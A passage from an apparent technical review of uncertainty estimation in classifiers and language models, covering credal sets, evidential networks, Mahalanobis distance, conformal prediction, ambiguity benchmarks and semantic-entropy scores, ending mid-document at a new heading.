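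For this reason, Wimmer and colleagues doubt that the two parts should add up to the total. For someone who knows nothing, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be as high as possible. If both have a maximum of 1 bit, nothing is left for the aleatoric part, even if the picture is ambiguous.

Mutual information measures how much the correct label would be expected to reveal about which model is right. One label shows which of two disagreeing networks is right, but it reveals little about an unknown share of cats. Mutual information is therefore a sensible guide to which inputs to label next, and Wimmer and colleagues note that researchers first proposed it for that purpose. It can mislead even there. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) points out that it only estimates how much uncertainty more data would remove in the long run, and that the error can be large. The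 paper recommends deriving measures of uncertainty from the decision at hand and its losses, much as Chow's rule does.

### Ranges of probabilities

A supervisor can keep the range of the networks' answers instead of averaging them. *probly* (2026) describes how to do this. For each label, we find the lowest and highest probability that any network gives, then keep every probability distribution within those limits. These distributions form a *credal set*.

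*Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) measures total uncertainty as the highest entropy of any distribution in the set, aleatoric uncertainty as the lowest, and epistemic uncertainty as the difference between them. This gives the same figures as before for the blurred animal, the fox and the sofa. But under complete ignorance, when the chance of a cat could be anything from 0% to 100%, the difference is now 1 bit, the highest possible score.

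Another flaw of the gap is that it can score equally wide ranges differently. Wimmer and colleagues make this complaint about mutual information, which is 0.04 bits when the chance of a cat is spread evenly from 30% to 70%, but 0.08 bits when it is spread evenly from 45% to 85%. The difference is larger for credal sets with the same limits, whose gaps are 0.12 and 0.39 bits. With two labels, a supervisor can use the width of the range instead. With more than two, it is harder to choose a measure of size. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) cites a finding that the volume of the set is of limited use. One reason is that a set can be wide in one direction and still have zero volume, as when it rules out "fox" but leaves the choice between "cat" and "dog" completely open.

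A credal set can serve directly as the set of probabilities in maxmin expected utility. Suppose the chance of a cat is between 70% and 95%, and the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for abstaining. In the worst case, 70%, answering "cat" has an expected penalty of 0.3, so the supervisor should abstain. If it used the middle of the range, 82.5%, the expected penalty would be 0.175 and it should answer.

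But a range taken from an ensemble adds no new information. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that it still reflects only the disagreement caused by random starting points. For the sofa, the range has no width. The belief functions in Manchingal's method imply a credal set without an ensemble, and the width of that set serves as the epistemic estimate. With either method, someone has to check what the range means. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) treats it as an open question whether existing representations have a sound statistical interpretation.

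### Networks that estimate their own evidence

Running ten networks takes about ten times as much computation as running one. *Evidential* networks are meant to provide similar information in a single run. They output a number for each label that should work like a count of examples. For the blurred photograph with 500 cats and 500 dogs on record, the ideal output would be 501 and 501, because each count starts at 1. With one cat and one dog it would be 2 and 2, and with no records 1 and 1. The ratio of the numbers gives the label probabilities, and their total shows how much evidence supports those probabilities, which Keynes called the weight of the evidence.

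Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that common training methods do not produce such counts. With unlimited data, the best output for each label is

1 + (true probability of the label)/λ

where λ is a number that developers choose before training. If λ is 0.01, the outputs for the blurred photograph are 51 and 51. The epistemic estimate is then 0.007 bits, and it stays there however many more pictures the developers collect. If λ is 0.1, the outputs are 6 and 6. The epistemic estimate rises to 0.058 bits and the aleatoric estimate falls from 0.993 to 0.942, although neither the photograph nor the data has changed.

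Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues similarly conclude in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) that these epistemic estimates are relative, not absolute. A higher estimate may indicate a less familiar input, but it does not measure how much the network has left to learn.

Evidential networks can still be useful detectors. Shen and colleagues explain that training pushes the total evidence up for familiar inputs, so a low total can warn that an input is unfamiliar. If developers supply sample outliers, they can train the network to give those a low total. Without such samples, the total for an unfamiliar input may be arbitrary. To get uncertainty estimates that do shrink as data grow, Shen and colleagues train several networks on different parts of the data, then train a single network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This saves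 computation when the system is in use, but developers still have to train the ensemble.

### Distance from the training examples

A more direct approach is to check whether an input resembles the training data. Before a network computes its label scores, it converts the image into a list of numbers, called features. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far these features are from the nearest class:

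*d*(*x*) = min over *c* of (*z* − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ_c)ᵀ

Here *z* is the list of features, μ_c is the average list for class *c*, and Σ records how much the features vary within classes and how they vary together. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input that differs from the class average by 5 on the first feature has a distance of 25. One that differs by 10 on the second has a distance of only 1, because differences of that size are common on that feature.

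Mukhoti and colleagues use density instead of distance. They train an ordinary classifier and fit a multidimensional bell curve to the features of each class. To get the density, they add the curves, weighting each by how common its class is. This is the "distance rejection" that Boatas and colleagues used for catalytic converters, applied to features a network has learned.

The supervisor should check the density before the entropy. If the density is low, it should distrust the answer and ignore the softmax output. If the density is high, it can use the entropy of the softmax output to decide whether the input is ambiguous. The order matters because aleatoric uncertainty has no meaning for an input that never occurs in the training distribution, since there are no label frequencies to measure.

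Distance scores can also confuse ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones. A squiggle halfway between a 4 and a 9 may be far from the average of either class, and Mukhoti and colleagues note that one earlier method would treat it much like an unfamiliar input. This does not always happen. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found no correlation between Mahalanobis distance and human disagreement about labels, so they suggest pairing such a score with a separate measure of ambiguity.

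All these scores assume that unfamiliar inputs have unusual features. This assumption fails in *feature collapse*, when a network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, and their features overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as less familiar than a familiar image only 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance.

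Mukhoti and colleagues try to prevent this by constraining the network during training so that distances between features stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs. If feature distances must be at least half the input distances, for example, two inputs 10 units apart must have features at least 5 units apart. The constraint can preserve a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but it can't create one. It may also preserve differences that don't matter, since two photographs of the same cat in different light can differ in almost every pixel.

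Even an accurate density is limited, because it shows how common an input is among familiar inputs but not among unfamiliar ones. The rule by Franc and colleagues needs the ratio of the two densities, *g*(*x*). Li and colleagues give an example in which a single measurement follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for familiar inputs and on 2 for unfamiliar ones. Measurements of −2 and 2 have the same density under the familiar curve, but 2 is about 7 times as common among unfamiliar inputs as among familiar ones, while −2 is about 400 times as common among familiar ones.

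A detector that uses the correct density for the familiar data ranks an unfamiliar measurement as less familiar than a familiar one 86% of the time. If the developers wrongly centred the density far below 0, the detector would treat larger measurements as less familiar and rank the pair correctly 92% of the time. A more accurate model of the familiar data can therefore produce a worse detector. Density gives the right ranking if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over all possible values, but developers rarely have a reason to assume that.

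### Sets of labels

A classifier can also return every label that fits an input. In the earlier example, measurements from the two classes follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2. The central 95% of the first class lies between −1.96 and 1.96, and the central 95% of the second lies between 0.04 and 3.96. So a measurement of 1 fits both classes, 3 fits only the second, and 10 fits neither.

Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, built such sets for photographs, using the density of each class's features. A set with many labels indicates an ambiguous input, and an empty set indicates an input unlike the training examples. Since each class has its own density and threshold, developers can add a missing class without retraining the whole classifier.

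The meaning of an empty set depends on the rule for including labels. Suppose the classifier instead keeps every label with a softmax probability of at least 60%. The blurred animal, with 50% for each label, gets an empty set, while the sofa, with 99% for "cat", gets that one label. Hechtlinger and colleagues warn that sets built from label probabilities are most likely to be empty for the most ambiguous inputs, which should get several labels.

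Conformal prediction provides thresholds without assuming bell curves. Developers reserve some labelled examples. For each possible label, the system calculates how strange the new input would be if that label were correct, for instance by its distance from the nearest training example with that label. The label's *p-value* is roughly the share of reserved examples that are at least as strange. The system keeps every label whose p-value is above a chosen level, ε.

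Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, apply this to problems with two labels. They treat a set with both labels as ambiguity rejection and an empty set as novelty rejection. In the standard setting, the set misses the correct label with probability ε. An empty set always misses it, so the error rate among sets with one label is

(ε − share of empty sets)/(share of sets with one label)

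If ε is 5%, and 2% of the sets are empty and 80% have one label, then 3.75% of the single-label answers are wrong. With the same ε, at most 5% of familiar inputs can get an empty set. But these results assume the new input comes from the same source as the old ones, so they do not guarantee that an unfamiliar input will get an empty set.

The choice of ε can change the apparent reason for doubt. In the bell-curve example, a measurement of 0.9 has a p-value of 0.37 for the first class and 0.27 for the second. The set has both labels when ε is 5%, one label when it is 30%, and none when it is 40%. Looking at the p-values directly avoids this problem. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues call the largest p-value the *credibility* of the prediction, and define its *confidence* as one minus the second largest. Low credibility suggests an unfamiliar input, while high credibility with low confidence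 suggests an ambiguous one.

An input can get two labels without being ambiguous. At a measurement of 0.1, the first class is about six times as likely as the second, but the 95% set still includes both. Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, describe a more extreme case with ten features, where the first separates the classes well and the other nine are noise. Many inputs still get both labels, because density sets are built without comparing the classes.

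Guan and Tibshirani instead compare each class with a batch of new, unlabelled inputs. For each class, they train a classifier to tell its training examples from the batch. If an input looks much more typical of the batch than of any listed class, the method gives it an empty set of labels. The batch can provide some of the information about unfamiliar inputs that a density lacks. The method assumes that each listed class still looks as it did in training. If the training images show cars only by day, a car at night might count as an outlier even though "car" is a listed class.

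### Do detectors answer the right question?

Li and colleagues argue that any detector built on an ordinary classifier measures the wrong thing. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns what separates cats from dogs, but the supervisor needs to know whether the input is either. The uncertainty between "cat" and "dog" is high for a blurred cat or dog, which belongs in the data, and may be low for an aeroplane, which does not. Combining this uncertainty with a feature distance does not help if the features contain nothing that distinguishes the aeroplane from cats and dogs.

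Another argument against using epistemic uncertainty is that it disappears as the amount of familiar data grows without limit, because the model's parameters become fully determined, although unfamiliar inputs still exist. In one test, a linear layer on top of fixed features got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as training data was added.

The claim that epistemic uncertainty must disappear with unlimited data seems too general, since the result may depend on the type of model. Shen and colleagues describe an ideal ensemble whose members, given unlimited data, agree about familiar inputs but still disagree about unfamiliar ones. Young's toy case shows how this is possible, since a million examples of type A do not reduce the doubt about type B. A linear layer has far less freedom, so enough familiar examples can determine its answers for all inputs.

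The first argument is harder to answer. Even the ideal ensemble measures only doubt about which listed label is correct. If every network labels a bicycle "pedestrian", the ensemble shows no disagreement. The detectors can still be useful, because doubt about the listed labels can be a good clue that an input is unfamiliar. But they are likely to fail when a new class lacks the features that the network learned to use, and developers cannot rule that out by testing on familiar inputs.

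Li and colleagues also ask whether developers want to detect every change in the input. For a car at night, a correct answer is better than a warning that the input has changed. In one of their experiments, training a network to be uncertain about sample outliers reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by over 10%.

### Which layer of uncertainty does each signal measure?

The signals correspond only partly to the layers that decision theorists distinguish.

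| Condition | Closest signal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Average entropy of the networks | Means little if the input is unfamiliar |
| Ellsberg ambiguity | Mutual information or the width of a credal set | Covers only the probabilities that the networks happen to give |
| Model misspecification | No direct signal, though low density is a clue | Networks can also be wrong about inputs that look familiar |
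| Unawareness | No direct signal, though an empty set is a clue | A listed class in new conditions can also produce one |

An ensemble's answers show how much the networks disagree but not whether they are all wrong. A density score adds outside evidence by checking whether the input resembles the cases the networks got right. But it gives no warning if a new disease produces scans that look just like those of an old one, because only the correct labels have changed.

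Of these outputs, only an empty set can mean "none of the listed labels". But the car at night and the bicycle may both produce one, so someone has to look at the picture to tell whether the classifier needs more night-time photographs of cars or a new label for bicycles.

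## How well do these signals work on images?

To test these signals, researchers need images known to be ambiguous and others known to be unfamiliar. Unfamiliar images are easy to get, because researchers can damage an ordinary image or take one from another dataset. Ambiguous images are scarcer, so Weiss and colleagues built a generator called AmbiGuess to make more, then compared 16 supervisors in a study published in 2023. Other researchers have since tested larger networks and real photographs.

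### Making ambiguous digits and clothes

AmbiGuess uses an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which one learns to compress an image into a few numbers and the other learns to rebuild the image from them. Here each image becomes two numbers, the coordinates of a point on a plane. The second network can turn a point that matches no existing image into a new picture, so a point between the 3s and the 8s may produce a picture that resembles both.

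On a map of all ten digits, the path from 0 to 7 might cross the area for 4, so Weiss and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each pair of digits. During training, a discriminator network helps push the two digits into separate clusters, for example around (−3, 0) and (3, 0), with a nearly empty gap between them. AmbiGuess picks points from this gap and favours areas where a small move changes the picture a lot, which makes the pictures more varied.

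The discriminator also estimates how well each point fits each of the two digits, and AmbiGuess scales these estimates to add up to one and uses them as the label probabilities. For the test images, Weiss and colleagues kept only pictures whose two probabilities differed by at most 0.25, so the more likely label never had a probability above 62.5%. They made 20,000 training images and 10,000 test images of digits, and the same numbers of clothes, shoes and bags in the style of the Fashion-MNIST collection.

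These images would be unfamiliar as well as ambiguous to a classifier trained only on clean digits, so nobody could tell which property a supervisor had detected. Weiss and colleagues therefore added ambiguous images to the training set. The correct label was then among the networks' top two choices for 98% of the ambiguous digits, compared with 64% for networks trained only on clean ones. Accuracy on ordinary digits fell slightly, from 97.4% to 97.0%.

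Mukhoti and colleagues built an earlier collection, Ambiguous-MNIST, also by decoding mixtures of two digits. They took the labels from an existing digit classifier and used uncertainty scores to choose which images to keep. Weiss and colleagues object that this is circular, since the collection may favour supervisors that use similar scores. They also found that 37% of its supposedly ambiguous images had unambiguous labels.

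People often disagree with those labels too. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026), 480 people labeled samples from MNIST and Ambiguous-MNIST. For each of the ten digits, they answered whether the picture showed it or said they were unsure. Their majority answer differed from the original label for about 33% of the Ambiguous-MNIST sample, compared with 3% of the MNIST sample. The researchers chose the images partly by how hard they were for a simple network to classify, so the rates for the full collections may differ.

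Pavlovic and colleagues also considered the AmbiGuess digits but rejected them because most looked like two overlaid digits rather than something a person might write, and some images appeared in both the training and test sets. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the clothing images, since most pairs of classes have no real object halfway between them. A supervisor that does well on such images may be good at detecting overlaid pictures but not necessarily ambiguous handwriting.

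### Sixteen supervisors compared

Weiss and colleagues tested the supervisors on four kinds of problem image: ambiguous, corrupted, adversarial, and invalid. The corrupted images had ordinary kinds of damage, and the adversarial images were altered slightly to fool a particular network. The invalid images were clothes for the digit classifiers and digits for the clothing classifiers. The researchers repeated the tests with four network designs, trained five times each, and averaged the results.

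They scored the supervisors by AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen problem image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect supervisor gets 1. A result below 0.5 means the problem images usually get lower uncertainty scores than the normal ones.

| Supervisor | Classifier for | Ambiguous | Corrupted | Adversarial | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
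| Softmax entropy | Digits | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Softmax entropy | Clothes | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Mutual information of 20 networks | Digits | 0.84 | 0.84 | Not tested | 0.88 |
| Mutual information of 20 networks | Clothes | 0.57 | 0.76 | Not tested | 0.70 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Digits | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Clothes | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
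| Autoencoder | Digits | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Autoencoder | Clothes | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

Softmax entropy was excellent on ambiguous images and mediocre on the rest. Its results on adversarial images also depend on the attack. A weak attack changes the image just enough to flip the label, which leaves the network's confidence low, but a stronger one could push its confidence in the wrong label close to 100%.

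Mutual information is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty. But on digits, it detected ambiguous images exactly as well as corrupted ones, even though the networks had trained on thousands of similar ambiguous images.

Mahalanobis distance did well on everything except ambiguous images, where it scored 0.31. This means that an ambiguous digit was scored as more normal than an ordinary one 69% of the time. Weiss and colleagues take the result as confirmation that the distance detects only unfamiliar inputs, but a measure unrelated to ambiguity should score about 0.5. Perhaps the generated images are more alike than real handwriting, so each ambiguous test image has very close neighbours in the training set. The overlap that Pavlovic and colleagues found would add to this.

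The autoencoder in the table is a supervisor that flags any image it rebuilds badly. When trained on digits, it could not rebuild clothes, so it detected them almost perfectly. When trained on clothes, it detected digits no better than guessing, apparently because digits are simpler and it could rebuild them too. Testing only the version trained on digits would have made the method seem far more reliable than it is.

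These results all compare problem images with normal ones. Weiss and colleagues did not directly test whether a supervisor can tell ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones, but we can use their figures to calculate a minimum for how often it ranks the two correctly. For digit classifiers, an invalid image has a greater Mahalanobis distance than a normal one 98% of the time, and a normal image has a greater distance than an ambiguous one 69% of the time. Both are true at least 98 + 69 − 100 = 67% of the time, and in those cases the invalid image has a greater distance than the ambiguous one. For softmax entropy, which should be higher for the ambiguous image, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 97 + 21 − 100 = 18%.

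Weiss and colleagues conclude that developers need several different supervisors to cover every kind of problem image. Softmax entropy's low minimum is another reason not to rely on it alone.

Dirty-MNIST comes closer to a direct test. It combines MNIST, Ambiguous-MNIST and pictures of clothes. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) explains that networks train on both kinds of digit, so only the clothes are unfamiliar. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) calls it the "primary community standard" for testing both kinds of uncertainty in one family of networks. To do well, an epistemic score must rank clothes above both ambiguous and ordinary digits. This is the right comparison, but clothes are easy to distinguish from digits.

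### Do the two estimates measure different things?

The larger benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, from 2024, covered 19 methods on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger and more varied. For the twelve methods that produce a spread of predictions, the researchers used the entropy formula to split the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across these methods, so images that scored high on one kind of uncertainty usually scored high on the other.

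Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet and so less familiar. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this could account for a correlation of at most 0.45.

They also tested the methods on particular tasks. Nearly every method's uncertainty correlated with disagreement among human annotators at between 0.37 and 0.46. Mahalanobis distance was the best at detecting damaged photographs, but the researchers had tuned it on damage of the same severity, and its lead disappeared at the next level. The density method by Mukhoti and colleagues, which rests on a similar idea, came last.

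Mucsányi and colleagues recommend pairing Mahalanobis distance with an ordinary classifier's uncertainty. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.15, which seems promising, but a low correlation doesn't show that the scores are useful. Random scores would also have a correlation near zero, and a supervisor couldn't learn anything from them.

Most methods were about as good as an ordinary classifier's own uncertainty at predicting whether an answer was wrong, without diagnosing why. This ability hardly declined on ImageNet even when damage reduced accuracy to below 25%, but it declined along with accuracy on CIFAR-10. The methods' rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less for nine of the 13 tasks, so choosing a supervisor for photographs based on its results on handwritten digits would be risky.

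In *How disentangled are your classification uncertainties?* (2024, revised 2026), De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro argue that correlation is an unfair test. If ambiguous images really are less familiar, accurate estimates of the two uncertainties have to rise together. They propose changing one kind of uncertainty at a time instead. Training on fewer images should raise only the epistemic estimate, and mislabeling some training images should raise only the aleatoric one.

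The table shows their results for a group of networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. Each figure measures how strongly an estimate correlated with the networks' error rate as the training data changed.

| Change to the training data | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More wrong labels | 0.999 (ideal: 1) | 0.015 (ideal: 0) |
| Fewer images | 0.947 (ideal: 0) | 0.974 (ideal: 1) |

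The epistemic estimate behaved almost ideally, while the aleatoric estimate changed with both. De Jong and colleagues average the four distances from the ideal to get an "Uncertainty Disentanglement Error", which is 0 for perfect separation and about 0.25 here. These are averages over whole datasets, and they point out that good average separation does not guarantee good separation for individual images, which a supervisor has to decide on one at a time.

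The separation got much worse with pretrained networks. De Jong and colleagues took three copies of a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. The epistemic estimates were tiny, probably because the copies started out identical, and both correlations that should have been 0 were above 0.9. This result matters more in practice than the one for networks trained from scratch, because developers often start from a pretrained network to save time and data.

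In another test, they removed one class from the training data, trained on the rest, and checked whether each estimate was higher for examples of the missing class. They repeated this for every class in four datasets, including CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and a collection of wine measurements. The aleatoric estimate did at least as well as the epistemic one, though it should have been useless for this task. With ensembles, its average AUC-ROC was 0.743, against 0.741 for the epistemic estimate. With *dropout*, which runs one network many times with random parts switched off, the figures were 0.717 and 0.649.

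De Jong and colleagues suspect that feature collapse, rather than the formula for splitting uncertainty, causes the difficulty with missing classes, so they left this test out of their combined error. That is reasonable for judging formulas, but a supervisor has to handle missing classes whatever the cause. A low disentanglement error therefore does not show that a supervisor would notice a missing class.

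### Larger networks and real photographs

Inoshita and Ueno trained their five networks on photographs of faces, starting each from a copy of DINOv2, a large network pretrained on unlabelled images. They had to retrain every layer because the epistemic estimate hardly responded to damaged images when they retrained only the last one. This result fits the finding about pretrained networks.

The aleatoric estimate correlated with disagreement among the people who labelled the faces (0.66), but so did the epistemic estimate (0.59). On average, the two were almost equally good at detecting damaged faces (AUC-ROC of 0.587 for aleatoric and 0.599 for epistemic). The epistemic estimate did better on the most severe damage (0.699) and on pictures with no face (0.754).

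It barely responded to faces from a different collection (0.538), although the networks' accuracy fell from 86% to about 71%. Inoshita and Ueno consider this weak response desirable because the new photographs differ only mildly from the old ones. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from differences in how the two collections were labelled. Still, the error rate roughly doubled, and most users would want a warning about that.

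They also ran the direct comparison missing from the study by Weiss and colleagues. A damaged face had a higher epistemic estimate than an ambiguous but undamaged one only about 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. They then trained a small classifier to sort the images using seven measures of uncertainty. On kinds of damage absent from its training data, it reached 48%.

*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* reports that its eight networks all agreed on 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images even though the people who labelled them did not. The figure was 33.5% for a collection of faces. A supervisor that looks for disagreement between the networks' answers cannot flag these images.

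The 50.4% probably overstates the problem, because a single dissenting vote among about 51 people counts as disagreement. If each person clicked on the wrong category 1% of the time, they would be unanimous on 60% of clear images, and the other 40% would look ambiguous. The faces had at most ten votes each, so stray clicks affect them less.

Even people find it hard to tell ambiguous natural photographs from unfamiliar ones. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) looked for images in ImageNet's own validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. Of 2,123 candidates marked "uncertain", closer checking confirmed that 450 belonged to no class, while 765 contained an object from one of the classes and 908 remained ambiguous. Of another 474 candidates that at first seemed to belong to no class, 197 turned out to contain an object from one.

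### Images that are both ambiguous and unfamiliar

Most of these tests treat each image as either ambiguous or unlike the training data, but a blurred photograph can be both, because blur makes it look unfamiliar and hides information about what it shows. De Jong and colleagues avoided damaged images in their main tests for this reason. A network may have learned from its training data that blurred pictures are hard to label, in which case it is right to give them a high aleatoric estimate. The results for damaged faces are therefore less bad than they look, since the damage had probably made some of those faces ambiguous.

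Ambiguous digits were also unfamiliar to Weiss and colleagues' networks that had trained only on clean digits. These networks' softmax entropy on the ambiguous digits averaged 0.73, compared with 1.22 for networks that had trained on similar pictures, even though the digits were just as ambiguous in both cases. A supervisor that relies on entropy may therefore be more likely to overlook an ambiguous image when it is also unfamiliar, as might happen with an unclear ultrasound scan of a patient with an implant.

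Human disagreement is also an imperfect standard. De Jong and colleagues point out that people may disagree about a face because the telling details are hard to find, not because they are absent. In medicine, a test based on doctors' votes could therefore penalize a supervisor for being right. Dermatologists in the study by Cino and colleagues misdiagnosed some images of basal cell carcinoma. A supervisor that reported a high chance of that cancer on those images would have been correct, but such a test would have lowered its score.

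## Can language models tell an ambiguous question from a gap in their knowledge?

The image classifiers described so far choose from a fixed list of labels. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each step resembles classification, since the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. But the model can combine tokens into almost any answer, so nobody has to list the possible answers in advance. For example, it can write "fox" when asked which animal raids hen houses, even if its developers never considered that answer.

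A language model can phrase the same answer in many ways, which makes its uncertainty harder to measure. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings, so a model that gives one answer nearly all the probability may still divide that probability between phrasings. Researchers therefore often sample several answers to the same question, use another model to group those with the same meaning, and measure how evenly the probability is spread over the groups. They call this measure *semantic entropy*.

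### Three reasons for doubt

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of uncertainty in question answering, each of which calls for a different response. The table builds on one of the paper's examples.

| Question | Source of doubt | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Name one of India's officially recognised languages. | Several answers are right | Give any one of them |
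| Which officially recognised language do people speak in that region? | The question is underspecified | Ask which region |
| Which language of the Jammu region gained official recognition in 2003? | The model may not know | Look it up or abstain |

The first two questions are both ambiguous inputs, but of different kinds. Any correct answer to the first will do, just as annotators could correctly label the same pair of sentences in two ways. In the second, the user has one region in mind but does not say which, so the question is more like a skin photograph that does not show which condition the patient has. But the user knows the missing information, so asking for it is much easier than examining a tissue sample.

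### Testing 16 uncertainty scores

To compare the three sources of doubt on similar questions, Goloburda and colleagues took questions with several answers and used GPT-5 to write three versions of each: one with a single right answer, one that asks for any of the right answers, and one that leaves out something essential. Graduate students checked the results and had to edit 218 of the 592 underspecified questions, compared with 67 of the single-answer ones. GPT-5 often removed so much that only "Who said that?" remained, or so little that the question was still clear. The researchers discarded every set with a rejected question, which left 539 triplets.

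GPT-4.1, two Llama models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered the questions, and GPT-5 graded the answers. For an underspecified question, GPT-5 accepted only a request for clarification or a refusal to answer.

The researchers then calculated 16 uncertainty scores from four families. Some use the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Others measure how much several sampled answers agree. Hybrid scores, such as semantic entropy, combine the two approaches. Another hybrid, *semantic density*, measures how much of the probability lies on answers close in meaning to the model's main one. Finally, a *verbalized* score is the model's reply when asked how likely its answer is to be correct.

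To judge a score, we can discard the most uncertain answers first and track the accuracy of the rest. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly. If we discard answers at random, the remaining ones are still about 70% correct. With a perfect score, we would discard all the wrong answers first, so accuracy would reach 100% once 30% of the answers were gone. The *prediction–rejection ratio* measures where a real score falls between these extremes:

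PRR = (area for the score − area for random)/(area for perfect − area for random)

Each area lies under a curve that plots accuracy against the share of answers discarded, up to 75%. A ratio of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer or underspecified | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
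| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Number of different meanings | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |

All 16 average ratios fell when the researchers added either kind of ambiguous question. Semantic density was the best score on questions with one right answer, but not on the others. On the full mixture, it did worse than the plain probability of the answer.

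Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Between single-answer questions and those with several right answers, the ratio for semantic entropy hardly changed for Qwen (0.533 to 0.530) but fell from 0.743 to 0.237 for the larger Llama model. The ratio for GPT-4.1's verbalized confidence was 0.855 on single-answer questions, the highest of all, but only 0.295 on questions with several answers. Some of this may be chance, since GPT-4.1 got only 28 single-answer questions wrong and its ratio for those questions depends on how a score ranks the 28 errors.

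The models asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of the underspecified questions, and three of the five never did. However, the prompt required a one-sentence reply containing only the answer, so these rates are weak evidence of what the models would do in an ordinary conversation. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and none is a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering.

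### Too much uncertainty and too little

The two kinds of ambiguous question cause opposite errors. Suppose a model is asked to name a desert animal, knows eight, and is equally likely to name each. Every answer is right but has a probability of only 1/8, so an uncertainty score based on that probability is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A model guessing among eight equally likely candidates, only one of them right, would get the same score. Sampling several answers would not distinguish the two cases, because the answers would vary in both.

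The uncertainty score tends to be too low when a question is underspecified. A model asked when "that building" was built might assume the user means the Eiffel Tower and answer "1889" every time. The samples agree, so the model appears certain. Goloburda and colleagues found that answers to underspecified questions tended to get lower uncertainty scores than wrong answers to clear questions.

A supervisor cannot correct both errors by moving a single threshold. Allowing more uncertainty lets through more correct answers about desert animals but also more guesses about unnamed buildings, and allowing less blocks more of both.

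*MAQA* (2024), the source of the original questions, also reports that questions with several answers reduced the performance of uncertainty methods much more than the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, a widely used collection, did. The paper suggests that this is because most ambiguous questions still call for a single answer. That fits the building example, since a model that has settled on one meaning has only one answer to give.

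Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found that current uncertainty estimates work well on unambiguous questions but perform close to chance on ambiguous ones. To measure ambiguity, they estimated how probable each valid answer is by counting how often it appears with the question's key terms in large collections of text, as *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) explains. These counts do not depend on any model, but they measure how often people mention an answer rather than how good it is. If a question asks for a desert animal, for example, "camel" may appear in far more texts about deserts than "gerbil", though both answers are correct.

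*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) reports that Tomov and colleagues also gave a theoretical explanation, proving that scores based on consistency or ensembles are guaranteed to correlate with epistemic uncertainty only if aleatoric uncertainty is zero.

Suppose a model gives answers X and Y half the time each, so its entropy is 1 bit. We can measure the model's lack of knowledge by the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the model's. This is 1 bit if only X is right, but zero if X and Y are equally good, because the model's probabilities then match the true ones. The model's output is the same in both cases, so no calculation on that output alone can distinguish them. If we know that every question has only one right answer, we can infer from a split between X and Y that the model is missing something.

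A model's answers can agree with one another and still be wrong. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues that most uncertainty quantification methods measure how consistent a model's answers are rather than whether they are correct.

### Clarifying the question

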